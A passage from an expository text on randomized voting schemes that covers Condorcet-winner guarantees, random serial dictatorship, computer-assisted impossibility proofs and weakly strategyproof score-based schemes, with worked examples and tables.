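Under the randomized Copeland rule, a Condorcet winner wins whenever the randomly drawn pair includes it. Four alternatives form six pairs, and the Condorcet winner belongs to three of them, so it wins with probability 1/2. With m alternatives, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 of them, so it wins with probability 2/m.

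This is exactly twice the chance it would have if the organizers ignored the ballots and picked an alternative at random. With ten alternatives, its chance falls to 20%, and with the 1,001 alternatives of the earlier example, it falls to about one in 500.

Brandt and colleagues proved that no strongly strategyproof scheme for three or more voters can guarantee more than 2/m, even if it treats voters or alternatives unequally. They also proved that the randomized Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral scheme that reaches this limit. (With two voters, a Condorcet winner must be the favourite of both, so random dictatorship always picks it.)

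The proof starts by showing that treating voters or alternatives unequally cannot improve the guarantee for Condorcet winners. Randomly shuffling the names of the voters and of the alternatives before applying any strongly strategyproof scheme gives a scheme that is anonymous, neutral and still strongly strategyproof, and its guarantee is at least as good. So it is enough to check Barberà's family, the mixtures of point voting schemes and supporting size schemes.

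A supporting size scheme can pick an alternative only when the drawn pair includes it. This happens with probability 2/m, so no alternative can win with a higher probability.

Point voting schemes do worse because they depend only on an alternative's positions on the ballots, which do not determine whether it is a Condorcet winner. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and a third ranks b, c, a. Then a is the Condorcet winner, and b is second on two ballots and first on one. If one of the first two voters switches to c, b, a, then b becomes the Condorcet winner although its positions have not changed. A point voting scheme must therefore give b the same probability in both cases. If it guarantees every Condorcet winner a probability of at least α, then a and b must both have at least α in the original profile, so α is at most 1/2. The limit of 2/m would allow 2/3 with three alternatives. For more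 alternatives, Brandt and colleagues construct profiles in which at least half of the alternatives could each be the Condorcet winner given their positions, and they show that the guarantee is always below 2/m.

By the same argument, the randomized Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof scheme that reaches 2/m. Such a scheme cannot have a point voting part, and it must give each pair's whole weight to the majority's choice, however narrow the majority.

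Other schemes also reach the limit if neutrality is not required. For example, the organizers could arrange the alternatives in a circle, draw two neighbours at random and hold a majority vote between them. Each alternative is in two of the m neighbouring pairs, so a Condorcet winner again has a 2/m chance of being chosen.

With an odd number n of voters, the randomized Borda rule gives a Condorcet winner a probability of at least 1/m + 1/(mn), barely more than the 1/m from a uniformly random pick. The earlier five-voter election, where the Condorcet winner a got 6/15, meets this bound exactly. In large electorates, every other point voting scheme sometimes gives the Condorcet winner less than 1/m.

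The limit applies to guarantees that hold in every election, and a scheme can do much better in a particular one. Drawing a ballot and tossing a coin between its top two alternatives is strongly strategyproof, and in the 1,001-alternative example it picks the shared second choice with probability one half. But the scheme never picks a Condorcet winner that everyone ranks third, and a Condorcet winner can be everyone's third choice if the voters disagree about which two alternatives are better.

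### How much of a scheme is random dictatorship

Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem applies only to schemes that never choose a Pareto-dominated alternative. Brandt and colleagues point out that choosing one with probability, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be just as good in practice, and that the theorem alone does not rule out an otherwise attractive scheme that does so. They call a scheme β-ex post efficient if it never gives a dominated alternative a probability above β.

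They also measure how close a scheme is to random dictatorship. Any strongly strategyproof scheme can be written as a mixture of a random dictatorship with weight γ and another strongly strategyproof scheme with weight 1 − γ, and their measure is the largest γ for which this is possible. The second scheme must be strategyproof because otherwise even the uniform lottery would count as partly dictatorial. With m alternatives, that lottery is equivalent to choosing one voter's favourite with probability 1/m and otherwise picking uniformly among the other alternatives.

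For each voter, there is a smallest amount of probability that swapping the top two alternatives on their ballot can move, across all profiles. γ is the sum of these amounts over all voters. Under the randomized Borda rule with ten alternatives and n voters, each swap moves 1/(45n), so γ is 1/45. Under the randomized Copeland rule, γ is zero because one voter's swap often leaves the majority between the two alternatives unchanged.

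The relaxed theorem from the last section can be written as γ ≥ 1 − mβ. With ten alternatives and β = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, everything other than random dictatorship has a total weight of at most 10⁻⁹⁹.

The bound rules nothing out once β reaches 1/m, because the uniform lottery gives every alternative probability 1/m regardless of the ballots and contains no random dictatorship (γ = 0). The hard part of the proof is showing that no scheme with γ = 0 has a lower β.

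In a mixture of duples, each alternative has one probability when every voter ranks it first and another when every voter ranks it last. Over all the alternatives, these probabilities always add up to 2, because in a duple on x and y, the probabilities of x and y add up to 1 when every voter prefers x to y, and again when every voter prefers y to x. On average, then, a unanimous favourite and a unanimous last choice have a combined probability of 2/m. For some pair, the combined probability is therefore at most 2/m, which leaves at least (m − 2)/m for the other m − 2 alternatives. At least one of these has a probability of 1/m or more, although the unanimous favourite dominates it.

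Unilateral parts are harder because each voter's swaps may be ineffective for only one particular pair of alternatives. After making the scheme more symmetric, Brandt and colleagues construct a profile in which no alternative can get a probability above β. Since the m alternatives' probabilities sum to 1, β must be at least 1/m. They then combine the two cases.

If γ is the largest possible weight, the remainder contains no random dictatorship, so it sometimes gives a dominated alternative probability at least 1/m. The whole scheme then gives that alternative at least (1 − γ)/m. This cannot exceed β, so γ is at least 1 − mβ, which proves the theorem. With four or more alternatives, the only anonymous schemes that meet the bound exactly are mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the uniform lottery.

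Even if the probability of each dominated alternative is capped, their combined probability can be large, since there may be many of them. Brandt and colleagues note that an anonymous and neutral scheme with γ = 0 sometimes gives dominated alternatives a combined probability of at least one half.

### Trading majority support against efficiency

For ten alternatives and a large electorate, the main strongly strategyproof schemes compare as follows.

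| Scheme | Least a Condorcet winner can get | Most a dominated alternative can get | Share of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Uniform lottery | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Randomized Borda rule | just over 10% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 20% | 17.8% | 0 |

The randomized Copeland rule is the best of these for Condorcet winners, but it is worse than the uniform lottery for efficiency. If every voter ranks x first and y second, y still beats every alternative except x, so it wins 8 of the 45 pairs.

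No strongly strategyproof scheme can avoid this trade-off. With at least four alternatives and five voters, a scheme that guarantees a Condorcet winner α must sometimes give a dominated alternative at least

β = α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

The proof compares y in the profile just described with a Condorcet winner in another profile that nobody ranks first and that wins each contest by the smallest possible majority. A point voting scheme gives y at least as much probability as this Condorcet winner, because y is second on every ballot and the Condorcet winner is never ranked above second. A supporting size scheme credits y with m − 2 unanimous victories and the Condorcet winner with m − 1 narrow ones. A unanimous victory never counts for less than a narrow one, so y gets at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) times the Condorcet winner's probability.

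Among anonymous and neutral schemes, only mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the randomized Copeland rule achieve equality. If there are ten alternatives and a fair coin decides which of the two rules to use, a Condorcet winner has at least a 10% chance of being chosen and a dominated alternative has at most an 8.9% chance. This mixture is only slightly better than the uniform lottery on these two measures, but it chooses a unanimous favourite 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the uniform lottery.

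### Approximating familiar voting rules

Another approach is to start from a well-known deterministic rule and look for a strongly strategyproof scheme that comes close to it. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, did this for rules that elect the alternative with the highest score. He measured a scheme by the worst-case ratio of the expected score of the alternative it draws to the highest score.

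| Target rule | An alternative's score | Best fraction a scheme can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | A constant multiple of 1/√m |
| Borda | Borda points | 1/2 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as m grows |
| Copeland | Pairwise contests won, with ties counting half | 1/2 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as m grows |
| Maximin | Number of supporters in its worst pairwise contest | At most 6/m |

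For plurality, uniform random dictatorship reaches this order of magnitude. Suppose there are 1,100 voters and 100 alternatives, one of which has 110 first places while the others have 10 each. Random dictatorship picks the leader one time in ten, so the chosen alternative's expected number of first places is 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, or 18% of the leader's total.

The results for Borda and Copeland are weaker than they look, because picking an alternative at random already guarantees half the highest possible score. That is the average alternative's score under either rule. With ten alternatives, the randomized Copeland rule raises the Copeland guarantee only to 5/9. The guarantee for maximin is even weaker, because an alternative's score can depend on one particular contest, which a random draw is unlikely to select.

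Procaccia conceded that these results were hard to read as a positive answer to the question in his title. He still preferred the randomized Borda and Copeland rules to a random pick, partly because the Copeland version never selects an alternative that loses all its pairwise contests. His proof for Copeland also implies that a strongly strategyproof scheme cannot guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 4/m in suitably large electorates. Brandt and colleagues later lowered this limit to 2/m.

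How bad the approximation looks depends on how it is measured. In *Strategyproof Approximations of Distance Rationalizable Voting Rules*, Service and Adams (2012) scored each alternative by the number of ballots that would have to change to make it the clear winner. If a clear winner must be everyone's first choice, the leader in the 1,100-voter election needs 990 changes and every other alternative needs 1,090. Random dictatorship's expected score is 1,080, only 9% above the minimum, and in any election it is at most twice the minimum. But for many rules based on majorities or Condorcet winners, they proved that no strongly strategyproof scheme does better than a random pick by more than a constant factor.

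Real improvement requires weakening strategyproofness. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) allowed schemes in which a voter can gain at most a little expected utility by lying, and found that a randomized scheme can then approximate any deterministic rule. According to Service and Adams, the permitted gain has to be larger than the order of 1/n, and well below that level the only schemes left are mixtures of unilaterals and duples.

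### Aiming for total welfare

A voting rule's score is only a stand-in for how well an outcome serves the voters. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) instead compares the expected sum of utilities with the highest possible sum, after scaling each voter's utilities so that their favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0.

By this standard, the randomized Copeland rule is worse than picking an alternative at random. Its guarantee is of order 1/m², compared with 1/m for a random pick. Suppose there are 100 alternatives, and three of them are each the favourite of a third of the voters. Each voter ranks the other two at the bottom and gets almost no value from the remaining 97 alternatives. Each of the three favourites loses to all 97 by two to one, so the rule picks a favourite only if it draws two of them, which happens in 3 of the 4,950 pairs.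 A random pick selects a favourite 3% of the time.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen showed that a strongly strategyproof scheme that uses only rankings can guarantee at most a fraction of order m^(−2/3) of the highest total, and they found one that achieves order m^(−3/4). Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, achieved order m^(−2/3) with a point voting scheme that draws a random ballot and, with equal chances, picks either its top alternative or a random one from its top m^(1/3).

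If each voter's utilities instead add up to 1, most of the worst-case welfare loss comes from using rankings alone, and strategyproofness adds surprisingly little. Even a manipulable scheme that uses only rankings can fall short of the best total by a factor of order √m. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) reports that for strongly strategyproof schemes the factor is at least of order √(m log m), and that a known point voting scheme attains it. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculated exact worst cases for point voting schemes with up to five alternatives and found them significantly better than the general bounds suggest.

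## What breaks when voters may be indifferent?

With strict preferences, uniform random dictatorship is anonymous, neutral, strongly strategyproof and ex ante efficient. But it requires every voter to have a single favourite. Suppose the drawn voter ranks a and b joint first, and everyone else prefers a to b. A coin toss between the two would pick b half the time, although a Pareto-dominates it. Extending the rule to weak preferences therefore requires a better way to break ties.

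### Random serial dictatorship

Random serial dictatorship puts the voters in a uniformly random order and lets later voters break the ties of earlier ones. The first voter keeps only their favourite alternatives, the second keeps only their favourites among those, and so on. If several alternatives remain at the end, every voter is indifferent among them, and the scheme picks one uniformly at random. When each voter has a single favourite, the first voter determines the outcome, so the scheme is the same as uniform random dictatorship.

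The scheme is anonymous, neutral, ex post efficient and strongly strategyproof. For any order of the voters, the earlier voters determine which alternatives a voter can choose from. By voting honestly, the voter keeps exactly their favorites among these, so lying cannot help. To see that the scheme is ex post efficient, suppose x Pareto-dominates y. No voter strikes out x while keeping y, and at least one voter prefers x and will strike out y if both are still there, so y never wins.

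The scheme is easy to run, but its probabilities are hard to calculate. Twenty voters can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* that the calculation is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is true even if every voter only divides the alternatives into good and bad ones.

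Their proof turns a counting problem into an election. It is #P-complete to count the ways to choose k sets from a given collection that together cover every element. The alternatives in the election are the elements and one extra, a. Each set has a voter who ranks its members last and everything else, including a, first. A few other voters, the opponents of a, rank it last and all the elements first. Then a wins exactly when the voters who come before the first opponent have eliminated every element, so their sets form a cover. One can work out how many covers of each size there are from the probability that a wins with different numbers of opponents.

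Checking whether an alternative can win at all is much easier than computing its exact probability of winning. Aziz and colleagues check by building an order of voters, at each step adding any voter who has the alternative among their favourites of those still available. If voters remain but none can be added, the alternative cannot win. Aziz and Mestre (2014), in *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship*, give methods that compute the exact probabilities quickly when there are few alternatives or few different ballots.

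The difficulty matters most when the probabilities represent shares of a budget or airtime. Organizers can draw a winner using one random order, but to divide a budget they must know the probabilities or estimate them by simulating many orders.

### An inefficient lottery

Random serial dictatorship is not ex ante efficient. Brandl and colleagues, in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, illustrate this with four voters:

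| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b and d tied |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a and c tied |
| 3 | a and d tied, then b, then c |
| 4 | b and c tied, then a, then d |

If voter 3 comes first, a and d remain. Voters 1 and 4 prefer a to d, and voter 2 prefers d to a, so a wins unless voter 2 comes next. Each voter comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, and the winners are as follows.

| First voter | a wins | b wins | c wins | d wins |
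|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

So a and b each have probability 7/24, and c and d each have 5/24. Under both this lottery and a coin toss between a and b, every voter gets one of their favourites half the time. Voters 1 and 2 are therefore indifferent between the two lotteries. Voters 3 and 4 prefer the coin toss, whatever their utilities, because it removes the 5/24 chance of their last choice, which is c for voter 3 and d for voter 4.

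As in the earlier example, the lottery is inefficient because it mixes c and d. Random serial dictatorship cannot avoid this, because it chooses the winner for each order of voters without regard to the other orders.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin first noticed the inefficiency while studying how to assign objects. Their example corresponds to a vote on 24 alternatives. In *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) found an example with four alternatives in which all four voters strictly prefer another lottery. They also proved that the scheme is ex ante efficient with at most three alternatives.

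### The impossibility theorem

Brandl and colleagues proved that no other scheme can repair this inefficiency without giving up another property. With at least four voters and at least four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme for weak preferences is both ex ante efficient and weakly strategyproof. Under any anonymous, neutral and ex ante efficient scheme, some voter can therefore sometimes lie to get a lottery that is better for them under every utility function consistent with their ranking.

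Three schemes show what becomes possible when one condition is dropped.

| Scheme | Anonymous | Neutral | Ex ante efficient | Weakly strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Serial dictatorship with a fixed order | no | yes | yes | yes |

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in expected pairwise majority support. Serial dictatorship with a fixed order works like the random version, except that the same voter always goes first.

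The table lists no scheme that fails only neutrality. Brandl and colleagues did not know whether one exists, though their proof needs only a weaker form of neutrality.

Several weaker results came first. Aziz and colleagues suspected in 2013 that the conditions conflict, but could prove it only for schemes that depend only on which alternative wins each pairwise majority vote. Their proof starts from three voters who rank a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and d, a, b, c. All three prefer b to c, so c must have probability zero. The proof then adds four pairs of voters, where the two voters in each pair have opposite rankings. The majorities don't change, so c must still have probability zero, although some of the new voters rank it first. No matter how the scheme divides the probability among a, b and d, one of the new voters can gain by swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their reported ranking.

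In 2014, Aziz, Brandl and Brandt extended the result to schemes that also use the sizes of the majorities. The two results left open whether the same holds for schemes that use other information from the ballots, such as random serial dictatorship.

In *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Brandl and colleagues also required the scheme to agree with uniform random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite. With at least four voters and four alternatives, no such scheme can be anonymous, neutral, ex ante efficient and weakly strategyproof.

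The proof ends with an election in which the four voters' favourites are c, b, a and b. The scheme must pick b with probability 1/2 and a and c with probability 1/4 each. The fourth voter ranks b, c, a, d. If this voter claims to like b and c equally, the other conditions require the scheme to pick b and c with probability 1/2 each. The chance of b stays the same, and the 1/4 chance of a becomes a chance of c, which the voter prefers. The lie therefore raises the voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits their ranking.

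The general theorem holds however the scheme treats strict ballots, so it also rules out schemes that depart from random dictatorship even when there are no ties.

### How the computer proved it

Computer proofs in social choice go back to Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin, who used them in 2008 and 2009 to rederive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings. According to *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), most later work has followed them in expressing ballots and axioms as a logical formula with true-or-false variables. A program called a SAT solver then checks whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. If none does, no rule satisfies all the axioms.

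*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) applies the same method to rules that return a full ranking. With two voters and five alternatives, there are 14,400 profiles and 120 possible output rankings for each. A SAT solver shows in less than a minute that no anonymous rule is both unanimous and strategyproof in this case.

Lotteries are harder to encode because probabilities are numbers. Brandl and colleagues therefore used an SMT solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with arithmetic. They believed nobody had applied one to social choice before.

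The proof first reduces the theorem to four voters and four alternatives. Any suitable scheme for a larger election could be applied to this case by adding voters who are indifferent among everything and adding alternatives that the original voters all rank last. Efficiency would give the added alternatives no probability, and the resulting scheme for the small election would inherit all four properties. It is therefore enough to show that no such scheme exists for four voters and four alternatives.

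If ties are allowed, a voter can rank four alternatives in 75 ways, so four voters can form 75⁴ = 31,640,625 profiles. Anonymity and neutrality make profiles equivalent when they differ only in the names of the voters and alternatives, which leaves 60,865 distinct cases.

For each profile R and alternative x, the formula has a variable for the probability that x wins. It contains four kinds of constraint:

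- The probabilities in each profile are at least zero and add up to 1.
- If renaming the alternatives and voters turns a profile into itself, alternatives that trade places have equal probability.
- If every lottery that mixes a certain set of alternatives is inefficient, at least one member of the set has probability zero.
- For each possible lie, the resulting lottery either gives some top group on the voter's true ballot less probability than the honest lottery, or gives every top group the same probability.

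The third constraint uses the fact that ex ante efficiency depends only on which alternatives have positive probability. The fourth follows directly from the definition of stochastic dominance.

In the four-voter example, if we swap a with b and c with d, voters 1 and 2 trade ballots, and so do voters 3 and 4. Therefore a and b must have the same probability, and so must c and d. Efficiency requires that c or d have probability zero, so both do, and the scheme must choose a and b with probability 1/2 each.

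A formula with all 60,865 profiles was too large to be practical. Brandl and colleagues instead began with this example and added the profiles that voters could reach through a short series of small changes to their ballots. They counted making or breaking a tie between two alternatives as one unit of change and reversing their order as two. With three changes of at most 1, 2 and 2 units, the conditions were compatible. Four changes of at most 1, 2, 1 and 2 units gave enough profiles for a contradiction, which one solver found in under three minutes. The theorem therefore holds even if voters consider only lies of at most two units.

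The solver also reduced the contradiction to 94 constraints (not counting the basic rules for probabilities), each of which is necessary. They involved 47 profiles, compared with 13 for the theorem on extending random dictatorship and 5 for the one on pairwise majorities.

Four different SMT solvers found that the 94 constraints contradict each other. The program that wrote the constraints could still have contained a mistake, so Brandl and colleagues tested it on known theorems and then translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. The user supplies the main steps of a proof, the system fills in the gaps, and a small core program checks each logical inference. The Isabelle proof is about 400 lines long and covers the definitions, the reduction to the small case and the contradiction, so its correctness does not depend on the solvers or the program that wrote the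 constraints.

### A proof by hand

The computer proof established the theorem but gave little sense of why it holds. It takes 14 pages when written out for human readers. Brandt and Lederer later found a proof that takes less than two pages and uses 13 profiles, or 10 if we count profiles that differ only in names as one.

Suppose a scheme for four voters and four alternatives meets all the conditions. The table shows what it would have to do in each profile. Braces mark ties, and the voters are arranged so that each step changes only one ballot.

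| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b,c}, {a,d} | {a,d}, {b,c} | {a,b}, c, d | {c,d}, a, b | a or c, 1/2 each |
| 2 | {b,c}, {a,d} | {a,d}, {b,c} | {a,b}, c, d | c, {a,d}, b | c at least 1/2, never d |
| 3 | {b,c}, {a,d} | {a,d}, {b,c} | b, a, {c,d} | c, {a,d}, b | c at least 1/2, never d |
| 4 | {b,c}, {a,d} | {a,d}, {b,c} | b, a, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | b or c, 1/2 each |
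| 5 | {b,c}, d, a | {a,d}, {b,c} | b, a, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | only b or c |
| 6 | {b,c}, d, a | d, {a,b}, c | b, a, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | only b or c |
| 7 | {a,c}, b, d | {b,d}, c, a | {a,b}, {c,d} | {c,d}, {a,b} | b or c, 1/2 each |
| 8 | {b,c}, d, a | {a,d}, b, c | {a,b}, {c,d} | {c,d}, {a,b} | b or d, 1/2 each |
| 9 | {b,c}, d, a | {b,d}, c, a | {a,b}, {c,d} | {c,d}, {a,b} | b for certain |
| 10 | {b,c}, d, a | {b,d}, c, a | {a,b}, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | b for certain |
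| 11 | {b,c}, d, a | {b,d}, c, a | b, a, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | b for certain |
| 12 | {b,c}, d, a | d, {a,b}, c | {a,b}, {c,d} | c, d, {a,b} | b for certain |
| 13 | {b,c}, d, a | d, {a,b}, c | {a,b}, {c,d} | {c,d}, {a,b} | b for certain |

Weak strategyproofness is a stronger condition when ballots may contain ties. A voter whose ballot has only two levels cares only about the total probability of the upper level, so they can compare any two lotteries. For such a voter, weak and strong strategyproofness are equivalent.

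Profiles 1, 7 and 8 are the earlier four-voter example with different names, so the scheme must toss a coin in each.

In profile 2, voter 4 could submit their ballot from profile 1 and get a coin toss between a and c. They would prefer that under every utility function if c had a probability below 1/2, so c must have at least 1/2. Alternative d has probability 0 because it is Pareto-dominated by a. In profile 3, voter 3 submits a different ballot. If this raised the total probability of a and b, voter 3 would have gained by lying in profile 2, so c still has at least 1/2.

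In profile 4, swapping b with c and a with d only makes voters 3 and 4 trade ballots. So b and c have equal probability, as do a and d, and c and d together have exactly 1/2. Voter 4 likes c best and d second, and could misreport to return to profile 3, where c has probability at least 1/2. To keep voter 4 from gaining this way, the scheme must give the whole 1/2 to c, and b gets the other half.

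In profile 5, voter 1's favourites are b and c, and submitting their ballot from profile 4 would guarantee one of them. A strategyproof scheme must therefore already choose b or c in profile 5, although voter 2 ranks both at the bottom. Only voter 2's ballot changes in profile 6. If a or d had any chance there, voter 2 could gain by submitting that ballot in profile 5, so the result is still b or c.

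In profile 9, voter 1's favourites are b and c, and they could guarantee getting one of them by submitting their ballot from profile 7. Voter 2's favourites are b and d, and they could guarantee getting one of them by submitting their ballot from profile 8. To be strategyproof, the scheme must therefore guarantee each voter a favourite when both vote honestly, so it must choose b, the only favourite they share.

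In profile 10, voter 4 breaks the tie between c and d. This cannot help voter 4, who has b on the bottom level, so c and d still have no chance. Alternative a has no chance either, because b Pareto-dominates it, so b wins for certain. In profile 11, voter 3 makes b their only favourite. Voter 3 could get b for certain by reporting their preferences from profile 10, so b must still win for certain.

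Profile 11 differs from profile 6 only in voter 2's ballot. We already know that only b or c can win in profile 6, where voter 2 prefers b to c. Voter 2 could get b for certain by switching to the profile 11 ballot, so b must win for certain in profile 6 too. The same kind of reasoning extends this result to profiles 12 and 13, as voter 3 and then voter 4 return to ballots with two levels.

But profile 13 differs from profile 8 only in voter 2's ballot. In profile 13, voter 2 likes d best but gets b for certain by voting honestly. If they submit their profile 8 ballot instead, they get a coin toss between b and d, which is better for them whatever their utilities. This contradicts weak strategyproofness, so the scheme cannot exist.

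The proof still needs neutrality, because the results for profiles 1, 4, 7 and 8 depend on treating symmetric alternatives alike. It therefore appears to remain open whether a scheme that favours some alternatives could meet the other three conditions.

### Condorcet winners

The theorem does not exclude schemes that are only ex post efficient, such as random serial dictatorship. However, no Condorcet-consistent scheme for weak preferences is weakly strategyproof, even if we do not require efficiency, anonymity or neutrality.

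This follows from a result in Brandt (2010), *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, about rules that return a set of winners and leave the final choice to an unknown tie-breaking method. The result uses Jerry Kelly's very cautious test, under which a voter prefers one set to another exactly when every member of the first is at least as good as every member of the second, and some member of the first is better than some member of the second. Any lottery over the first set that gives all its members a chance then stochastically dominates any such lottery over the second. So if voters can manipulate every Condorcet-consistent set rule by Kelly's test, every Condorcet-consistent scheme fails weak strategyproofness.

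An example with nine voters shows the conflict directly:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | b and c tied, then a |
| 2 | a and c tied, then b |
| 2 | a and b tied, then c |
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |

The first six voters cancel out in every pairwise contest, and the last three form a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Some alternative must have positive probability, so suppose a does. The two voters who rank only a last care only about avoiding it. If they switch one at a time to reporting c, b, a, weak strategyproofness requires that the probability of a not fall at either step. After both switches, c beats a by four votes to three and b by five to four, so c is the Condorcet winner and a should have probability zero, which is a contradiction. If b or c has positive probability instead, the same argument applies to the two voters who rank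 only that alternative last.

With strict preferences, the Condorcet rule is both Condorcet-consistent and weakly strategyproof, so the impossibility really is due to ties.

### Even-chance schemes

Random serial dictatorship often assigns uneven probabilities, such as 7/24 and 5/24. Brandt and Lederer asked whether an even-chance scheme could be ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof for weak preferences. They found that with at least three voters and three alternatives, the winner under any such scheme is either always a favourite of one fixed voter or always a favourite of at least one of two fixed voters. Such a scheme cannot treat all voters equally, and this time the theorem does not assume anonymity or neutrality.

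The proof looks for weak dictators, meaning voters who always have at least one favourite with a positive chance of winning. A small example shows that there cannot be three. Let three weak dictators have the following ballots, and let everybody else be indifferent:

| Weak dictator | True ranking | False ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | |
| Second | a and b tied, then c | b, c, a |
| Third | c, then a and b tied | |

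If everyone is honest, a Pareto-dominates b. The first voter's favourite a and the third voter's favourite c must both have a chance, so each gets 1/2. If the second voter submits the false ranking, b must have a chance as well, and each alternative gets 1/3. The second voter's chance of getting a or b rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The lie helps the second voter because the chances must be even, so adding b to the set takes probability away from c.

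The rest of the proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if only its members' favourites can win whenever they all submit the same ballot. If a voter is not a weak dictator, all the other voters form a decisive group. Brandt and Lederer show that when two decisive groups each have exactly one member the other lacks, the members they share are also decisive. Repeating this step shrinks the decisive group until only the weak dictators remain. There must be at least one, because otherwise the process would make every individual voter decisive, which is impossible when voters disagree. A final argument extends the weak dictators' control to profiles in which their ballots differ.

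Earlier researchers reached the same conclusion for strict preferences, but only by assuming much stronger forms of strategyproofness. When preferences are strict, some even-chance schemes are weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, and treat all voters equally.

Brandt and Lederer left open whether the pattern extends beyond even chances. Perhaps every ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof scheme for weak preferences can pick only alternatives that some voter ranks first, possibly tied with others. If so, these schemes, like random dictatorship, can never pick a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

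## Does a weaker ban on manipulation help?

Weak strategyproofness forbids only lies that benefit a voter whatever their utilities are. As the last section showed, this weaker condition helps little if ballots may contain ties. From here on we assume strict preferences, for which weak strategyproofness allows a large class of schemes that strong strategyproofness rules out.

### Schemes built from scores

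Brandt and Lederer construct these schemes from score functions, which give each alternative in each profile a score that is either a nonnegative number or infinity. An alternative's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. At most one alternative may have an infinite score, and that alternative wins with certainty.

The scores must also meet three conditions. Suppose a voter lifts y past x, the alternative just above it.

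- Localizedness: no scores change except those of x and y.
- Monotonicity: the score of y does not fall.
- Balancedness: the scores of x and y either both change or both stay the same. (There are exceptions for infinite scores, so that an alternative can become the certain winner, or stop being it, while the other's score stays put.)

Localizedness and monotonicity are Gibbard's two swap conditions, applied to scores instead of probabilities. Under a strongly strategyproof scheme, x loses exactly as much probability in a swap as y gains, so the probabilities can serve as scores, and every such scheme is score-based. Balancedness doesn't require the loss to equal the gain, so the total score can change, and a single swap can shift the probability of every alternative.

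Several of the schemes below are new, and some are familiar. The last two columns assume at least four alternatives.

| Score of an alternative | Resulting scheme | Ex post efficient | Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of first places | Uniform random dictatorship | yes | no |
| Number of first places, squared or raised to a higher power | Powers of plurality | yes | no |
| Copeland score | Randomized Copeland rule | no | no |
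| Infinite for a Condorcet winner, 1 for everything else | Condorcet rule | no | yes |
| Infinite for a Condorcet winner, a power of the Copeland score for everything else | Powers of Copeland with a guarantee | no | yes |

Squared plurality is easy to run. The organizer draws two ballots, putting the first back before drawing the second. If both rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the organizer draws a new pair.

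### A lie that pays for some voters

Suppose two voters rank b first, two rank c first, and a fifth ranks a first, then b, then c. Under squared plurality the scores of a, b and c are 1, 4 and 4, so a wins with probability 1/9 and b and c with probability 4/9 each. If the fifth voter ranks b first instead, the scores of b and c become 9 and 4, so b wins with probability 9/13 and c with 4/13.

Let u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. The voter's expected utility is 1/9 + (4/9)u(b) from voting honestly and (9/13)u(b) from lying. Lying is better only when u(b) exceeds 13/29 (about 0.45), but that is enough to show that squared plurality is not strongly strategyproof. Weak strategyproofness allows this lie because it reduces the chance of a from 1/9 to zero, which leaves a voter with a low enough u(b) worse off.

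The temptation grows with the power.

| Power | Honest chances of a, b, c | Chances of b, c after the lie | The lie pays if u(b) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 3/5, 2/5 | 1, so never |
| 2 | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 9/13, 4/13 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1/17, 8/17, 8/17 | 27/35, 8/35 | 0.20 |

This problem also grows with the electorate. If b and c have 50 supporters each and a has only one, a wins under squared plurality with probability 1 in 5,001. By switching to b, the lone supporter gives up that chance but raises b's probability by one percentage point. If the voter values a at 1 and c at 0, the switch is beneficial whenever they value b above 0.02. Weak strategyproofness therefore does not remove the wasted-vote problem familiar from plurality elections.

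### Why every lie has a cost

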